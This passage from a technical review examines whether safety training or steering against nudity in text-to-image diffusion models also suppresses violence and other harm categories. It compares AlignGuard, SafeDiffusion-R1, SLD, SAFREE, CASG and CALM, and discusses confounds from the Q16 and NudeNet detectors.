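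Park and colleagues acknowledge that DUO may affect harmless concepts that look very similar to the target, and suggest adding pairs that include them. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps DUO's closely matched design. It builds 800 pairs for nudity by deleting only the nudity terms from each prompt and making the safe image with SDEdit. Training seven experts on pairs like these would give a cleaner transfer table than training them on CoProV2.

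#### One writer and one pooled detector

The same language model wrote the training and test prompts from the same list of concepts, so an expert might respond to the style of a CoProV2 caption as well as its content. Prompts written by people offer a partial check. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the merged AlignGuard model cut the flagged rate by 86 percent on CoProV2 and by 69 percent on both I2P and the 932 user prompts in Unsafe Diffusion. Most of the suppression carried over to other writing styles. However, Liu and colleagues didn't test the single experts on these prompts, so the 0.93 transfer ratio applies only to CoProV2. The DUO violence model is the best available evidence that a similar ratio could hold for prompts written by people.

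As in the ESD test, the detectors don't separate the categories cleanly, so the sexual expert could lower the "violence" rate just by covering naked bodies. Nudity would have to be very common in the violence images to account for a 29-point drop, but the table doesn't show how common it was.

#### A control that would separate the explanations

A placebo expert, trained with AlignGuard's usual settings but on harmless pairs, would test the general pull directly. In one pair, the rejected image could show a gray, rainy street, and the preferred image could come from a very positive rewrite of the same caption. If this expert cut violence from 54 percent to about 25 percent, as the sexual-content expert did, the effect would not depend on learning about sexual content.

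If the placebo had little effect, the next step would be to train a sexual-content expert on edited pairs that differ only in nudity and contain no violence. A drop in violence would then suggest that the two categories share something inside the model. Both experts would need testing on human-written prompts, with separate detectors for nudity and violence. Checking that the images still match their prompts would catch general damage.

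The experiment would take little compute, because an expert for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trains in about two hours on one graphics card. The seven original experts may be harder to obtain, because Liu and colleagues announce the dataset, the test code and finished safe models on their project page, but no separate experts.

### Merging the experts

To suppress all seven categories, Liu and colleagues combine the seven experts into a single LoRA with a procedure called Co-Merge. If a developer instead loaded all the experts at once, their corrections could interfere with one another, and running them separately would multiply the computation required.

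Co-Merge treats each expert as a collection of numbered neurons. It runs 100 unsafe prompts, in equal numbers from each category, through the model with one expert loaded at a time. For every prompt and every neuron position, it records which expert responds most strongly. The merged LoRA then copies each neuron from the expert that won most often at that position. If $L_i^j(p_k)$ is the response of neuron $j$ in expert $i$ to prompt $p_k$, the chosen expert is

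$$m(j)=\arg\max_i\;\sum_{k=1}^{100}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[i=\arg\max_{r}\bigl|L_r^j(p_k)\bigr|\Bigr]$$

The bracket equals 1 when expert $i$ has the strongest response and 0 otherwise. The number of prompts makes little difference. With only ten prompts, the merged model's flagged rate was 8 percent instead of 7.

The merged model beat each of the seven experts in every category. The best individual expert, the hate expert, averaged 14 percent. The merged model's advantage suggests that the experts had learned partly different things despite their similar results. If all seven had learned the same correction, picking neurons from several of them should have helped little.

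The gain may also come from a larger merged correction, since Co-Merge selects the neurons with the strongest responses. Simple averaging, which doesn't favor strong neurons, gave a flagged rate of 14 percent. Increasing the LoRA's rank, which lets it make more complex changes, lowered the rate from 7 to 3 percent without adding any new category, but somewhat reduced image quality. Merging seven experts trained on the same category from different random starts could separate the effect of category variety from that of correction strength.

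Training one LoRA on all the categories together worked much less well. Its seven results average about 20 percent. Liu and colleagues print an average of 16, which can't be right because 16 is the lowest number in the row. Five of the seven single experts have a better average than the corrected figure. Covering more categories in the training data visibly helped only when the experts were trained separately and then merged. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on a narrower set of images makes it easier to learn the features that make a scene violent or sexual.

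Other researchers have confirmed the merged model's results. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the version released for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 CoProV2 prompts. The flagged rate fell from 28.2 percent with the original model to 4.2 percent with the merged one. Liu and colleagues had measured a much higher rate for the original model, 51 percent, even though both teams used Q16 and NudeNet. But the relative drop was 85 percent, almost the same as the 86 percent Liu and colleagues found. On I2P, the two teams found relative drops of 68 and 69 percent. Relative drops therefore seem easier to compare between studies than flagged rates.

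Merging also worked on larger models and suppressed some concepts that weren't in the training data. The flagged rate on CoProV2 fell from 51 to 12 percent on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 49 to 9 percent on SDXL. Liu and colleagues ran the seven-by-seven test only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so we can't tell from these figures whether a single expert would spill over as strongly on a larger model.

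## Reinforcement learning on nudity prompts only

SafeDiffusion-R1, which Kumar and colleagues released in May 2026, also shows strong spillover from nudity to violence. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with about 1,900 unsafe prompts, all about nudity, and its flagged rate on I2P's violence prompts fell from 46 to 17 percent. The transfer ratio is 0.78, close to the 0.76 of AlignGuard's sexual expert on CoProV2. But the model also learned from a reward, and some of the phrases that define the reward mention violence, gore and weapons.

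### The steering reward

Grok, a language model, wrote the nudity prompts. Kumar and colleagues added more than 7,100 harmless prompts about the number, color and position of objects. The image generator produces images for all these prompts, and HPSv2, a model related to CLIP that predicts which images people prefer, scores them. HPSv2 turns a text or an image into a vector, called an embedding, and the score measures how closely the image's vector aligns with the prompt's.

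So that nudity prompts don't reward nude pictures, Kumar and colleagues first shift their embeddings along a safety direction. If $\mu_{\text{safe}}$ and $\mu_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the average embeddings of a list of safe phrases and a list of unsafe ones, the direction is

$$v=\frac{\mu_{\text{safe}}-\mu_{\text{unsafe}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{safe}}-\mu_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert}$$

They add $\alpha v$ to the prompt's embedding $z_p$ and scale the result back to length 1. The reward for an image $x$ is its match with the shifted prompt:

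$$R(x,p)=z_x\cdot\frac{z_p+\alpha v}{\lVert z_p+\alpha v\rVert}=\frac{z_x\cdot z_p+\alpha\,(z_x\cdot v)}{\lVert z_p+\alpha v\rVert}$$

The main experiments use $\alpha=0.5$. The image generator still receives the original prompt, so it learns to respond to nudity prompts with images that fit milder prompts.

The right-hand side splits the reward into two parts. One measures how well the image fits the prompt as written, and the other measures how far the image points in the safety direction. Suppose a nude picture scores 0.30 on the first part and −0.10 on the second, while a clothed version of the same scene scores 0.26 and 0.06. With $\alpha=0.5$, the totals are 0.25 and 0.29 before the division, which is the same for both, so the clothed picture gets the higher reward.

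Keeping the first part matters. When Kumar and colleagues simply multiplied the CLIP score by −1 and trained on nudity prompts alone, nudity almost disappeared, but the model drifted toward structureless images that fit no prompt.

The model is trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each image only with others from the same prompt. In the main experiments, the model makes 16 images per prompt. Raw rewards wouldn't be comparable across prompts, because they are usually about 0.25 to 0.30 for harmless prompts but less than 0.08 for explicit images under the shifted prompt. Without the comparison within groups, the nudity prompts would dominate the training.

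This comparison also limits what the model can learn about other harms. If none of the 16 images for a nudity prompt contains a weapon, a reward for avoiding weapons does not favor any of them over the others. But a general preference for wholesome pictures can affect the ranking whenever some of the images are grim and others pleasant.

### Results in the seven categories

The table gives flagged rates on I2P in percent, with the relative drop in brackets. A negative drop is an increase. The last column shows Unsafe Anchor, a variant that uses a different safety direction.

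| Prompt category | Original | SafeDiffusion-R1 | Unsafe Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 60.2 | 11.6 (81%) | 27.2 (55%) |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 14.6 (75%) | 26.2 (56%) |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 15.9 (67%) | 36.8 (23%) |
| Hate | 44.2 | 16.0 (64%) | 30.7 (30%) |
| Violence | 46.3 | 17.3 (63%) | 32.0 (31%) |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 26.0 (35%) | 40.4 (−1%) |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 25.1 (33%) | 39.6 (−5%) |
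| Overall | 48.9 | 18.1 (63%) | 33.4 (32%) |

In the main model, suppression spread to every category, but much less to harassment and illegal activity. The transfer ratios were 0.41 for harassment and 0.43 for illegal activity, compared with 0.93 for shocking content. Suppression spread more evenly in AlignGuard's sexual expert, with ratios of 0.86 for harassment and 0.81 for illegal activity, but that test used prompts written by a language model.

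The I2P keywords may help explain the gap. Schramowski and colleagues searched for terms such as "mocking" and "bullying" to find harassment prompts, and "theft", "vandalism" and "drug use" to find illegal activity. A picture of theft need not contain bare skin or blood. The keywords for shocking content include "bodily fluids" and "obscene gestures", which are closer to what a model trained on nudity prompts might have learned to avoid. Harassment and illegal activity also started with the lowest flagged rates, so false positives could make up more of the images still flagged after training.

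The model probably could not have lowered the violence rate by much just by clothing people. NudeNet found 304 exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks in the original model's images for the 4,703 I2P prompts. If there was one image per prompt, at most 6.5 percent of the images showed any of these, and many of those would have come from sexual prompts. The violence rate fell by 29 percentage points. Q16 may also flag suggestive images that NudeNet misses, but these would have to be very common among the images for violence prompts to account for the whole drop.

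#### Comparison with models trained on all the harms

Kumar and colleagues compare their model with earlier methods, several of which apparently had an advantage because they targeted the other harms directly. *Receler* (2023) adds small modules to the image generator and trains them to remove a concept even when an attacker rewords the prompt. For the seven-category test, its developers trained it on a list of harms that included hate, harassment and violence. *CASteer* (2025) changes the outputs of the cross-attention layers during generation. For this test, it steers away from the average of seven directions, one for each category.

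SafeDiffusion-R1 still had the lowest overall flagged rate, at 18 percent, compared with 27 percent for Receler and 26 percent for CASteer. In the two categories with the weakest spillover, however, targeting the harm directly worked better than relying on spillover from nudity suppression. Receler had a rate of 22 percent for harassment, compared with 25 percent for SafeDiffusion-R1, and CASteer had a rate of 18 percent for illegal activity, compared with 26 percent for SafeDiffusion-R1.

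The drops may be smaller than the table shows. The numbers for the original model are identical to those in *Receler*, which used NudeNet and Q16 together. Kumar and colleagues name only Q16 for their own seven-category test. If they used the *Receler* numbers as their baseline and scored their own images with Q16 alone, the "before" rates would include images that only NudeNet caught, which would exaggerate the drops. The effect would probably be largest for sexual prompts. It wouldn't affect the comparison between SafeDiffusion-R1 and the Unsafe Anchor variant, as long as both went through the same test.

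### Other harms in the safe phrases

Kumar and colleagues present the seven-category result as generalization to harms outside the training domain. This description fits the training prompts, which covered only nudity, better than it fits the reward.

The shorter of their two lists has five safe phrases. One is "a non-violent, non-sexual image", and another includes "no nudity, no gore, no weapons". The other three describe safe or appropriate pictures in general terms, including a "PG-rated photo", which would normally exclude gore as well as nudity. All three unsafe phrases describe sexual content. The safety direction therefore runs from pornography toward a broad idea of acceptable images, rather than from naked people toward clothed ones.

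Such a list already introduces information about violence into training. Although the nudity prompts don't mention violence, the reward can still be higher for less violent images whenever the images in a group differ in how violent they are. A stricter test of spillover would use closely matched phrases, such as "a photo of a naked person" and "a photo of a clothed person", so that the direction contained as little as possible besides nudity.

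The wording alone doesn't show how much this leak matters, though. An embedding model could partly miss the "no" in "no gore", and the phrase might then even make gore more likely. Nudity prompts also probably produce few pictures of weapons, so "no weapons" would seldom affect the group comparison.

### Removing the safe phrases

The Unsafe Anchor variant offers some evidence, because it seems to drop the safe phrases altogether. Kumar and colleagues describe it in more than one way. The paper calls it a strict penalty on unsafe images "without positive anchors" in one place and labels it a negative anchor in another, which makes it easy to confuse with the failed experiment that multiplied the score by −1. The model card by Kumar and colleagues lists a version called "empty-positive", with no safe phrases and three unsafe ones. The most likely reading is that the variant keeps the steering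 reward but uses only the unsafe average, so that

$$v=-\frac{\mu_{\text{unsafe}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{unsafe}}\rVert}$$

Under this reading, every unsafe prompt and every phrase in the reward concerns sexual content, so the variant is a better test of spillover from nudity than the main model.

The variant and the main model both reduced exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks by about 99 percent. NudeNet counted 3 in the variant's images and 4 in the main model's, down from 304 in the original's. The gap was wider when feet, bellies and armpits were included, with 15 body parts for the variant and 31 for the main model, down from 646.

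Their spillover was nonetheless very different. The variant's overall flagged rate was 33 percent, almost twice the main model's 18 percent. Violence fell by 31 percent, compared with 63 percent for the main model, and harassment and illegal activity did not fall at all. Suppressing nudity almost completely was therefore not enough to produce the main model's wide spillover. General damage probably does not explain the difference, because the two models matched everyday captions about equally well.

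The variant's own 31 percent drop for violence is the better estimate of how much this method suppresses violence when trained against nudity alone. It is about half the headline effect, but more than twice the 14 percent drop from the mildest ESD-u edit. The baseline problem applies here too, so the true figure could be lower.

The gap was also large on sexual prompts, where Q16 flagged 27 percent of the variant's images although NudeNet found almost no exposed bodies. Kil and colleagues use Q16 only for the six categories other than nudity, because its learned prompts describe inappropriate content in general. The flagged images without nudity might show suggestive poses, blood or something harmless.

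#### A general pull again

Removing the safe phrases did not hurt the results for violence and shocking content more than those for harassment or illegal activity, though it should have if the words "gore" and "weapons" were responsible for the main model's lower flagged rates. The variant's rate was 14 to 16 percentage points higher than the main model's in five of the seven categories, including violence, harassment and illegal activity. The gap was 21 points for self-harm and 12 for shocking content.

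Such an even change looks more like the model learned a general preference for wholesome pictures than that it learned about particular harms. The preferred images in AlignGuard's training pairs may have had a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues also report that all seven rates fell steadily during training, with the sexual rate falling fastest. Either a gradual shift toward wholesome pictures or features shared by the harms would produce that pattern.

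The detector may also partly explain why the change is even. Q16 is built on CLIP, according to Kil and colleagues, and HPSv2 is a CLIP-type model. One of the safe phrases is "appropriate image", which is nearly the opposite of what Q16 detects. Training could have changed the pictures in ways that both models associate with appropriateness, even if a person would still see the same harmful scene. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two models are not identical. A detector unrelated to CLIP would give a more convincing result.

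The variant also doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the safe phrases. In the main model, subtracting one average from the other cancels much of what the two lists share, such as the fact that all the phrases describe images. The variant has no safe average to subtract, so its direction keeps this shared content and pushes pictures away from it. Some of the variant's poor results could come from this less precise direction rather than from the absence of words about other harms.

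### Which training produced the main result

It is unclear which phrase lists were used to train the main model. According to the paper, the main experiments used the short lists, with five safe and three unsafe phrases. But the model card attributes the 18 percent result to a version with 25 safe and 20 unsafe phrases, and describes that version as the paper's main one. The longer safe list adds everyday descriptions such as "a bright, uplifting scene" and "a cute animal photo". If the model card is right, the reward directly favored cheerful pictures, and a fall in every kind of harm would be less surprising.

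The documents are also not fully consistent about whether the main model's unsafe training prompts were all about nudity, though most of the evidence suggests they were. The model card describes the unsafe prompts as only about nudity, and the paper lists the main model's object composition score under the heading of nudity plus harmless prompts. But the paper's appendix links the longer lists to experiments that also used more than 30,000 prompts from Liu and colleagues' safety dataset, which covers all seven harm categories. If the main model was trained on those prompts, its results on violence and self-harm would not be spillover.

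The model card and the paper also differ on the nudity counts. The model card lists both the 18 percent flagged rate and the 15 NudeNet detections for the 25-phrase version. In the paper's tables and on the project page, the 15 detections belong to the Unsafe Anchor variant, which had a flagged rate of 33 percent, while the model with the 18 percent rate had 31 detections.

Other researchers could resolve much of this without training anything, because Kumar and colleagues have released the long-list, short-list and empty-positive versions. Testing all three and retesting the original model on the same I2P prompts would remove the doubt about the baseline. If the short-list version did nearly as well as the long-list one, the cheerful phrases could not be the main cause. Testing the effect of "gore" and "weapons" would take one more training run, with those words deleted and the other safe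 phrases kept.

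## Steering away from the wrong harm category

Training against one harm can reduce another, either because the two harms may overlap inside the model or because the training may disturb weights that every prompt uses. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) helps distinguish these explanations because it steers the image during generation without changing any weights. If steering away from sexual content also removes blood, the unmodified model probably represents the two in overlapping ways, unless the steering has degraded the image.

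On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Xiang and colleagues found that steering away from sexual content halved the flagged rate on violence prompts, but steering away from violence lowered the rate on sexual prompts by only 12 percent. Steering away from hate made sexual images slightly more common.

### The guidance at each step

How strongly SLD steers each part of the latent depends on the weight $\mu$ in its safety term $\gamma$:

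$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\bigl(1,\;s_S\,|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)|\bigr) & \text{if } \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)<\lambda\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $c_p$ is the user's prompt, $c_S$ is the unwanted text, $s_S$ is a safety scale and $\lambda$ is a threshold. Schramowski and colleagues print a maximum in place of the minimum, but their explanation that a larger scale sets more of the weights to 1 requires a minimum. A warm-up period delays the steering for the first few steps so that the layout of the picture can form. A momentum term strengthens the steering wherever it keeps pushing in the same direction.

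The weakest of the method's four presets starts after 15 steps and uses a threshold of 0, while the strongest starts immediately with a threshold of 1 and a scale of 5,000. With the standard list of 20 harms, the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images flagged on I2P fell from 39 percent without the method to 29, 19, 13 and 9 percent with the presets, from weakest to strongest. Schramowski and colleagues think most of the remaining 9 percent are false alarms from Q16. On prompts for nudity, the medium preset tended to add a bikini, and the stronger ones added something closer to a dress.

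Xiang and colleagues use the strongest preset in their main experiments, and presumably in the ones described here. Its threshold and scale are so high that nearly every weight equals 1. SLD then no longer picks out particular parts of the latent, and apart from the momentum term the whole formula reduces to

$$\bar\epsilon\approx\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_S)\bigr]$$

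This makes the method a fairly direct probe. Whatever the model associates with the unwanted text, the program subtracts at full strength.

### One category at a time

Xiang and colleagues took 500 sexual and 500 violence prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a collection for testing video generators. They checked images from the sexual prompts with NudeNet alone, counting any exposed body part, and images from the violence prompts with Q16 alone. The table shows the percentage flagged on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

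| Steering away from | Sexual prompts | Violence prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

With steering in place of training, the transfer ratio is 0.53 from sexual content to violence and 0.13 from violence to sexual content. Every kind of steering affected violence prompts, but steering strongly affected sexual prompts only when the unwanted text mentioned sexual content.

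General damage to the pictures may account for some of the drop in violence. In Xiang and colleagues' main experiments, SLD lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions from 31.4 to 29.2. They did not test steering away from a harmless word such as "bicycle" for comparison. But badly damaged pictures should also have shown fewer naked bodies, and steering away from hate or illegal activity barely changed the rate of sexual content.

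Steering away from illegal activity reduced violence by 65 percent, more than steering away from sexual content did. This is probably because the standard list of harms includes the word "weapons" under illegal activity, alongside theft and vandalism. In a second run, Xiang and colleagues steered with only the category name, "illegal activity", and violence fell by 34 percent. Some of the apparent overlap between categories therefore depends on which words a researcher lists under each category.

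The increase from hate steering is small: 5.2 points, or 26 images if there was one image per prompt. By contrast, AlignGuard's hate expert, which used preference tuning on the same model, cut the sexual rate by 80 percent. If hate and sexual content share no useful direction in the original model, the expert's spillover probably came from something in its training, such as the general shift toward pleasant scenes.

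### Other keywords, another method and a newer model

Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with different keywords, with a different safeguard called SAFREE, and with Stable Diffusion 3. SAFREE works on the prompt before the model generates an image. It finds the subspace spanned by the harmful keywords' vectors, a flat region within the text encoder's space, and removes the part of the prompt's vectors that lies inside it.

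The first two columns below are transfer ratios. The other columns are flagged rates in percent, first with steering that matched the prompts and then with steering that covered all the categories.

| Setup | Sexual to violence | Violence to sexual | Sexual prompts, matched | Sexual prompts, all | Violence prompts, matched | Violence prompts, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, standard 20 keywords | 0.53 | 0.13 | 3.2 | 48.8 | 6.2 | 13.6 |
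| SLD, 7 category names | 0.42 | 0.66 | 12.2 | 42.9 | 12.2 | 14.2 |
| SLD, 42 detailed keywords | 0.56 | 0.15 | 2.8 | 25.8 | 5.8 | 13.6 |
| SAFREE | 0.67 | −0.04 | 32.6 | 63.0 | 22.0 | 26.6 |
| SLD on Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 7.8 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.0 |

The lopsided pattern held with the detailed keywords and with SAFREE, but not in the other two rows. On Stable Diffusion 3, the two ratios were almost equal. With bare category names, the pattern reversed. Steering away from the single word "violence" cut the sexual rate from 67.2 to 32.9 percent. The 32.9 figure needs some caution, because with one image for each of 500 prompts, every rate would be a multiple of 0.2 percent, and three of the rates in that run, including this one, are not.

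Hate steering gave similar results. It raised the sexual rate by more than five points with the standard keywords, the bare names and SAFREE, but by only 0.2 points with the detailed list. On Stable Diffusion 3, it lowered the rate by 0.8 points. So negative spillover is possible, but the evidence comes from one old model and depends on the wording.

### Why pooling categories weakens the steering

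Xiang and colleagues found that listing every harm a developer wants to block protects less well than naming only the one relevant to the prompt. They call the interference between categories "harmful conflict". On sexual prompts, adding the other categories raised the flagged rate from 3.2 to 48.8 percent.

Two vectors are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose the direction toward sexual content is $(1, 0)$ and the direction toward hate is $(-0.5, 0.87)$, so both have length 1 and the angle between them is 120 degrees. Subtracting the first moves an image one full unit away from sexual content. Subtracting the second moves it half a unit *toward* sexual content, which would be negative spillover. Their average is $(0.25, 0.43)$, and subtracting that moves the image only a quarter of a unit away from sexual content. For two directions of equal length at an angle $\theta$, averaging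 preserves this share of the original push:

$$\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}$$

Unrelated directions, at right angles, lose half their strength. Only identical directions lose nothing.

SLD does not literally average vectors. The text encoder reads all the keywords as one text, and the network makes one noise prediction from it. To see how much of each category survives, Xiang and colleagues computed a retention ratio at every step:

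$$\frac{g_{\text{all}}\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_{\text{all}}\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert}$$

The ratio is the cosine of the angle between the pooled direction $g_{\text{all}}$ and the direction $g_c$ for category $c$. On sexual prompts, the ratio for the sexual direction was notably low, so the pooled text was steering in a different direction. A cosine ignores length, so it doesn't show whether the pooled push is also weaker. If it is, SLD can't compensate, because the weights never exceed 1.

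The measured rates only partly fit the sketch. Adding hate to sexual content raised the rate only from 3.2 to 5.8 percent with the standard keywords, but from 2.8 to 28.2 percent with the detailed ones. A single fixed angle also can't explain why one category affects another more than the reverse, since the angle between them is the same either way. The network computes new directions for every image and every step, so two categories could overlap on a battlefield scene and conflict on a bedroom scene. Xiang and colleagues find that the directions shift as an image forms.

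They also plot the category directions in three dimensions, where some point in opposite ways. This is weaker evidence than it looks because they made the plots with principal component analysis, which normally begins by subtracting the average of all the vectors. That step removes whatever the categories have in common, and the remainders have to point in different directions because they add up to zero.

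In all five setups, steering away from all the categories together left fewer flagged images than steering away from any single mismatched category, with one exception. On sexual prompts, steering away from the word "violence" alone worked better than steering away from the full list of category names.

Xiang and colleagues' remedy, Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), compares the prompt's direction with the direction of each harm category at every generation step and steers away from only the closest match. Combined with SLD, it lowered the flagged rate on 3,443 T2VSafetyBench prompts from 25.2 to 9.8 percent, without visibly worsening results on everyday captions. Generating an image took 10.3 seconds instead of 4.0, because the network must make a prediction for every category.

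On I2P, CASG cut SLD's remaining flagged rate by 61 percent for sexual prompts, but by 14 percent for violence and 1 percent for harassment. Pooling therefore seems to weaken suppression mainly for sexual content. The other categories may already lie closer to the pooled direction.

### The dispute over a single unsafe direction

A single safety direction for all harms can work quite well, though it should work badly if harms conflict. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* using a direction taken from a language model. They ran 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts through Llama 3.1. The pairs covered six categories, and the two prompts in each pair described nearly the same scene. They subtracted each unsafe prompt's vector from that of its safe counterpart and averaged the differences. They then used 27,000 harmless texts to learn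 a map from the language model's space to that of an image generator's text encoder. During generation, they added the mapped direction to the vector of every word in the prompt.

On all 4,703 I2P prompts, the flagged rate of FLUX.1 Schnell fell from 30.7 to 3.8 percent with the most aggressive of three maps, and to about 11 percent with the other two. A direction computed from unsafe prompts on the image generator itself lowered it to 8.5 percent. A random direction lowered it only to 28.1 percent, so disturbing the text vectors does not by itself explain the larger drops on this model.

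The random-direction control gave different results on other models. A random direction cut the flagged rate from 38.4 to 22.2 percent on Qwen-Image and from 30.4 to 17.1 percent on Z-Image-Turbo, but the images also matched their captions less well. The safety direction did better on both models, but its best result on Z-Image-Turbo, a flagged rate of 0.2 percent, came with a rise in FID from 31.7 to 73.5. The SLD experiments did not include this control, and its results suggest that general damage alone can remove over 40 percent of flagged images.

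Poppi and colleagues built their direction from all six categories, so they did not test whether a direction for one harm suppresses another. They also computed a separate direction for each category. Choosing among these with the correct I2P labels gave lower flagged rates than the combined direction, and the images matched the captions about as well. This agrees with Xiang and colleagues' finding that a single direction helps, but less than the one for the correct category.

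#### Leaving sexual content out

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing spillover. Diffusion transformers are newer image generators whose denoising network has the same basic design as a language model. For their method, SafeDIG, Xue and colleagues rewrote harmful I2P prompts with as few changes as possible and recorded how the network's internal activity differed between the two versions. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small network describes each one as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The training data covered six I2P categories and left out sexual content.

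When applied to the middle layers of FLUX.1 Dev, these features barely changed the share of flagged images on sexual prompts, which went from 16.5 to 16.2 percent. The rate for violence stayed at 23.6 percent even though violence was in the training set, so this result is weak evidence about transfer. The features had more effect in the text encoder, where the average rate in the six trained categories fell by 19 percent and the sexual rate by 16 percent, a transfer ratio of 0.83. But the share of sexual prompts with at least one flagged image out of ten, a stricter measure, rose from 45 to 50 percent.

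Xue and colleagues next adapted the middle-layer version with a small set of sexual examples, keeping the dictionary of features fixed. The sexual rate fell to 11.8 percent, and the violence rate fell from 23.6 to 17.9 percent. When they repeated the whole procedure with violence as the category left out and then added, the violence rate again ended at 17.9 percent, so it made no visible difference to violence which of the two harms the new examples came from. The drop in violence after the first adaptation is not purely spillover, because that adaptation also replayed some examples from the original six categories. The complete method, which also chooses where in the network to intervene, reached a rate of 8.0 percent on sexual prompts when adapted with sexual examples.

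The clearest sign of spillover in the study by Xue and colleagues comes from the older methods they ran for comparison. They trained ESD on the six other categories of I2P and applied it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The average flagged rate in those categories fell by 19 percent, and the sexual rate fell by 33 percent, from 29.6 to 19.9. SAFREE, with keywords for the same six categories, lowered the sexual rate by 25 percent. On FLUX.1 Dev, ESD changed little and SAFREE raised the flagged rate in every category. Some I2P prompts carry more than one label, so the training may have included a few sexual prompts, and Xue and colleagues report no image-quality scores for these two methods. Even so, the drop on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large differs sharply from the result on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where steering away from other harms barely reduced nudity.

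#### The case against

Park, Lee and Shim (2026) argue in *Keep It CALM* that unsafe content is too varied for any single direction or small subspace to capture. They studied the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 30 unsafe terms for each of the seven I2P categories. For each category, they found the few directions along which its terms vary most, then measured how much the resulting subspaces overlap. A score of 1 means two subspaces coincide, and random subspaces would score about 0.01.

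The unsafe categories averaged 0.028, compared with 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories, such as food and animals, and 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. By this measure, unsafe categories such as violence and sexual content have little more in common than food and animals do.

Two other measurements support the same conclusion, but both have weaknesses. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions needed to describe a set of terms, was about 22 for a single category and 187 for all seven together. The pooled list has only 210 terms, so the rank can't go much higher, and Park and colleagues don't give the figure for harmless terms, which might be similar. They also built a subspace from six categories and found that it covered the seventh much worse than the other six. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a subspace fits the terms used to build it better than new ones.

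Park and colleagues found that removing a larger subspace to cover more harms distorted harmless terms from boxing, surgery and military history more than it distorted unrelated harmless terms.

Their alternative, CALM, pairs each unsafe term with a harmless counterpart, such as "bombing" with "loud sound". It compares the prompt with these pairs, selects up to three relevant categories, and moves only the offending words toward their harmless counterparts. It makes a similar correction during the first 30 percent of the denoising steps. On 379 I2P prompts, CALM reduced the average rate of the seven harms from 37.8 to 15.9 percent, as judged by a vision-language model.

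Choosing a single category, as CASG does, can also backfire. Park and colleagues tested CASG on Ring-A-Bell, a set of attack prompts designed to bring nudity back. Adding it to SLD cut the share of successful attacks from 65 to 48 percent, but adding it to SAFREE raised the share from 28 to 72 percent. With CALM, 8 percent succeeded. In a smaller test, CALM stopped attacks equally well when it could use all seven categories instead of three, so combining categories is not harmful in itself. CALM treats each category as a separate limit that a word must satisfy, so it does not weaken one category's correction by averaging it with another's.

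#### Partial overlap

These findings conflict less than the titles suggest, because the studies measured different things. Park and colleagues subtracted each category's average vector before comparing categories, so their overlap score describes how terms differ within a category, such as how a stabbing differs from a riot. The score leaves out any shift that all unsafe terms share relative to safe ones. Poppi and colleagues computed that shared shift.

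Another result from Park and colleagues indicates that the shift exists, but that some harmless terms share it. They trained a linear classifier, which sorts terms by their position along a single direction, to separate unsafe terms from harmless ones. It caught 94.5 percent of unsafe terms not seen in training. It also wrongly flagged 27 percent of harmless terms from neighboring subjects such as boxing and surgery, compared with 3.4 percent of other harmless terms.

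The two-vector sketch extends to this case. If $k$ category directions have equal length and every pair has the same cosine $\rho$, their average keeps this share of each category's own push:

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

The share is 1/7, or 14 percent, if the seven categories are unrelated, and 57 percent if the cosine between categories is 0.5. Averaging preserves what the harms have in common but weakens what is specific to each, so a pooled direction can remove many harmful images and still perform much worse than the direction for the matching category.

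Nobody has measured how large the common part is for images. Researchers could measure it with Poppi and colleagues' method by computing the direction from five categories, testing it on the sixth, and comparing the drop with the drop from a random direction of the same length.

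## How much of the measured spillover comes from the detectors and prompts

Most of the spillover figures so far depend on two image detectors, Q16 and NudeNet, and on prompts sorted into harm categories. The flagged rate for violence prompts can fall even if the model draws as much violence as before, because the detectors may have been reacting to nudity in those images, or the prompts may have described nudity as well as violence. The rate may also fall because a damaged model no longer draws the scene at all. These errors could account for all of the weakest spillover in the earlier tables, but not for the strongest.

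### Detectors that count any harm

Pooling Q16 and NudeNet means that the violence rate also counts images that show only nudity. Suppose a model makes 100 images from violence prompts and the detectors flag 43 of them, 37 that show violence and 6 that show only nudity. A developer then erases nudity and changes nothing else. The detectors now flag 37 images, so the violence rate appears to fall by 14 percent, although every violent image is still there.

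The totals of 43 and 37 are the real violence figures for the mildest "nudity" edit in Gandikota and colleagues' ESD test. The split between violence and nudity is invented, but it shows why we can't conclude from their result alone that violence fell.

This error is limited because erasing nudity can remove only the flags that nudity caused. In the same ESD test, the harassment rate fell from 34 to 16 percent. Nudity could explain the whole drop only if more than half of the flagged harassment images contained nudity and no other harm.

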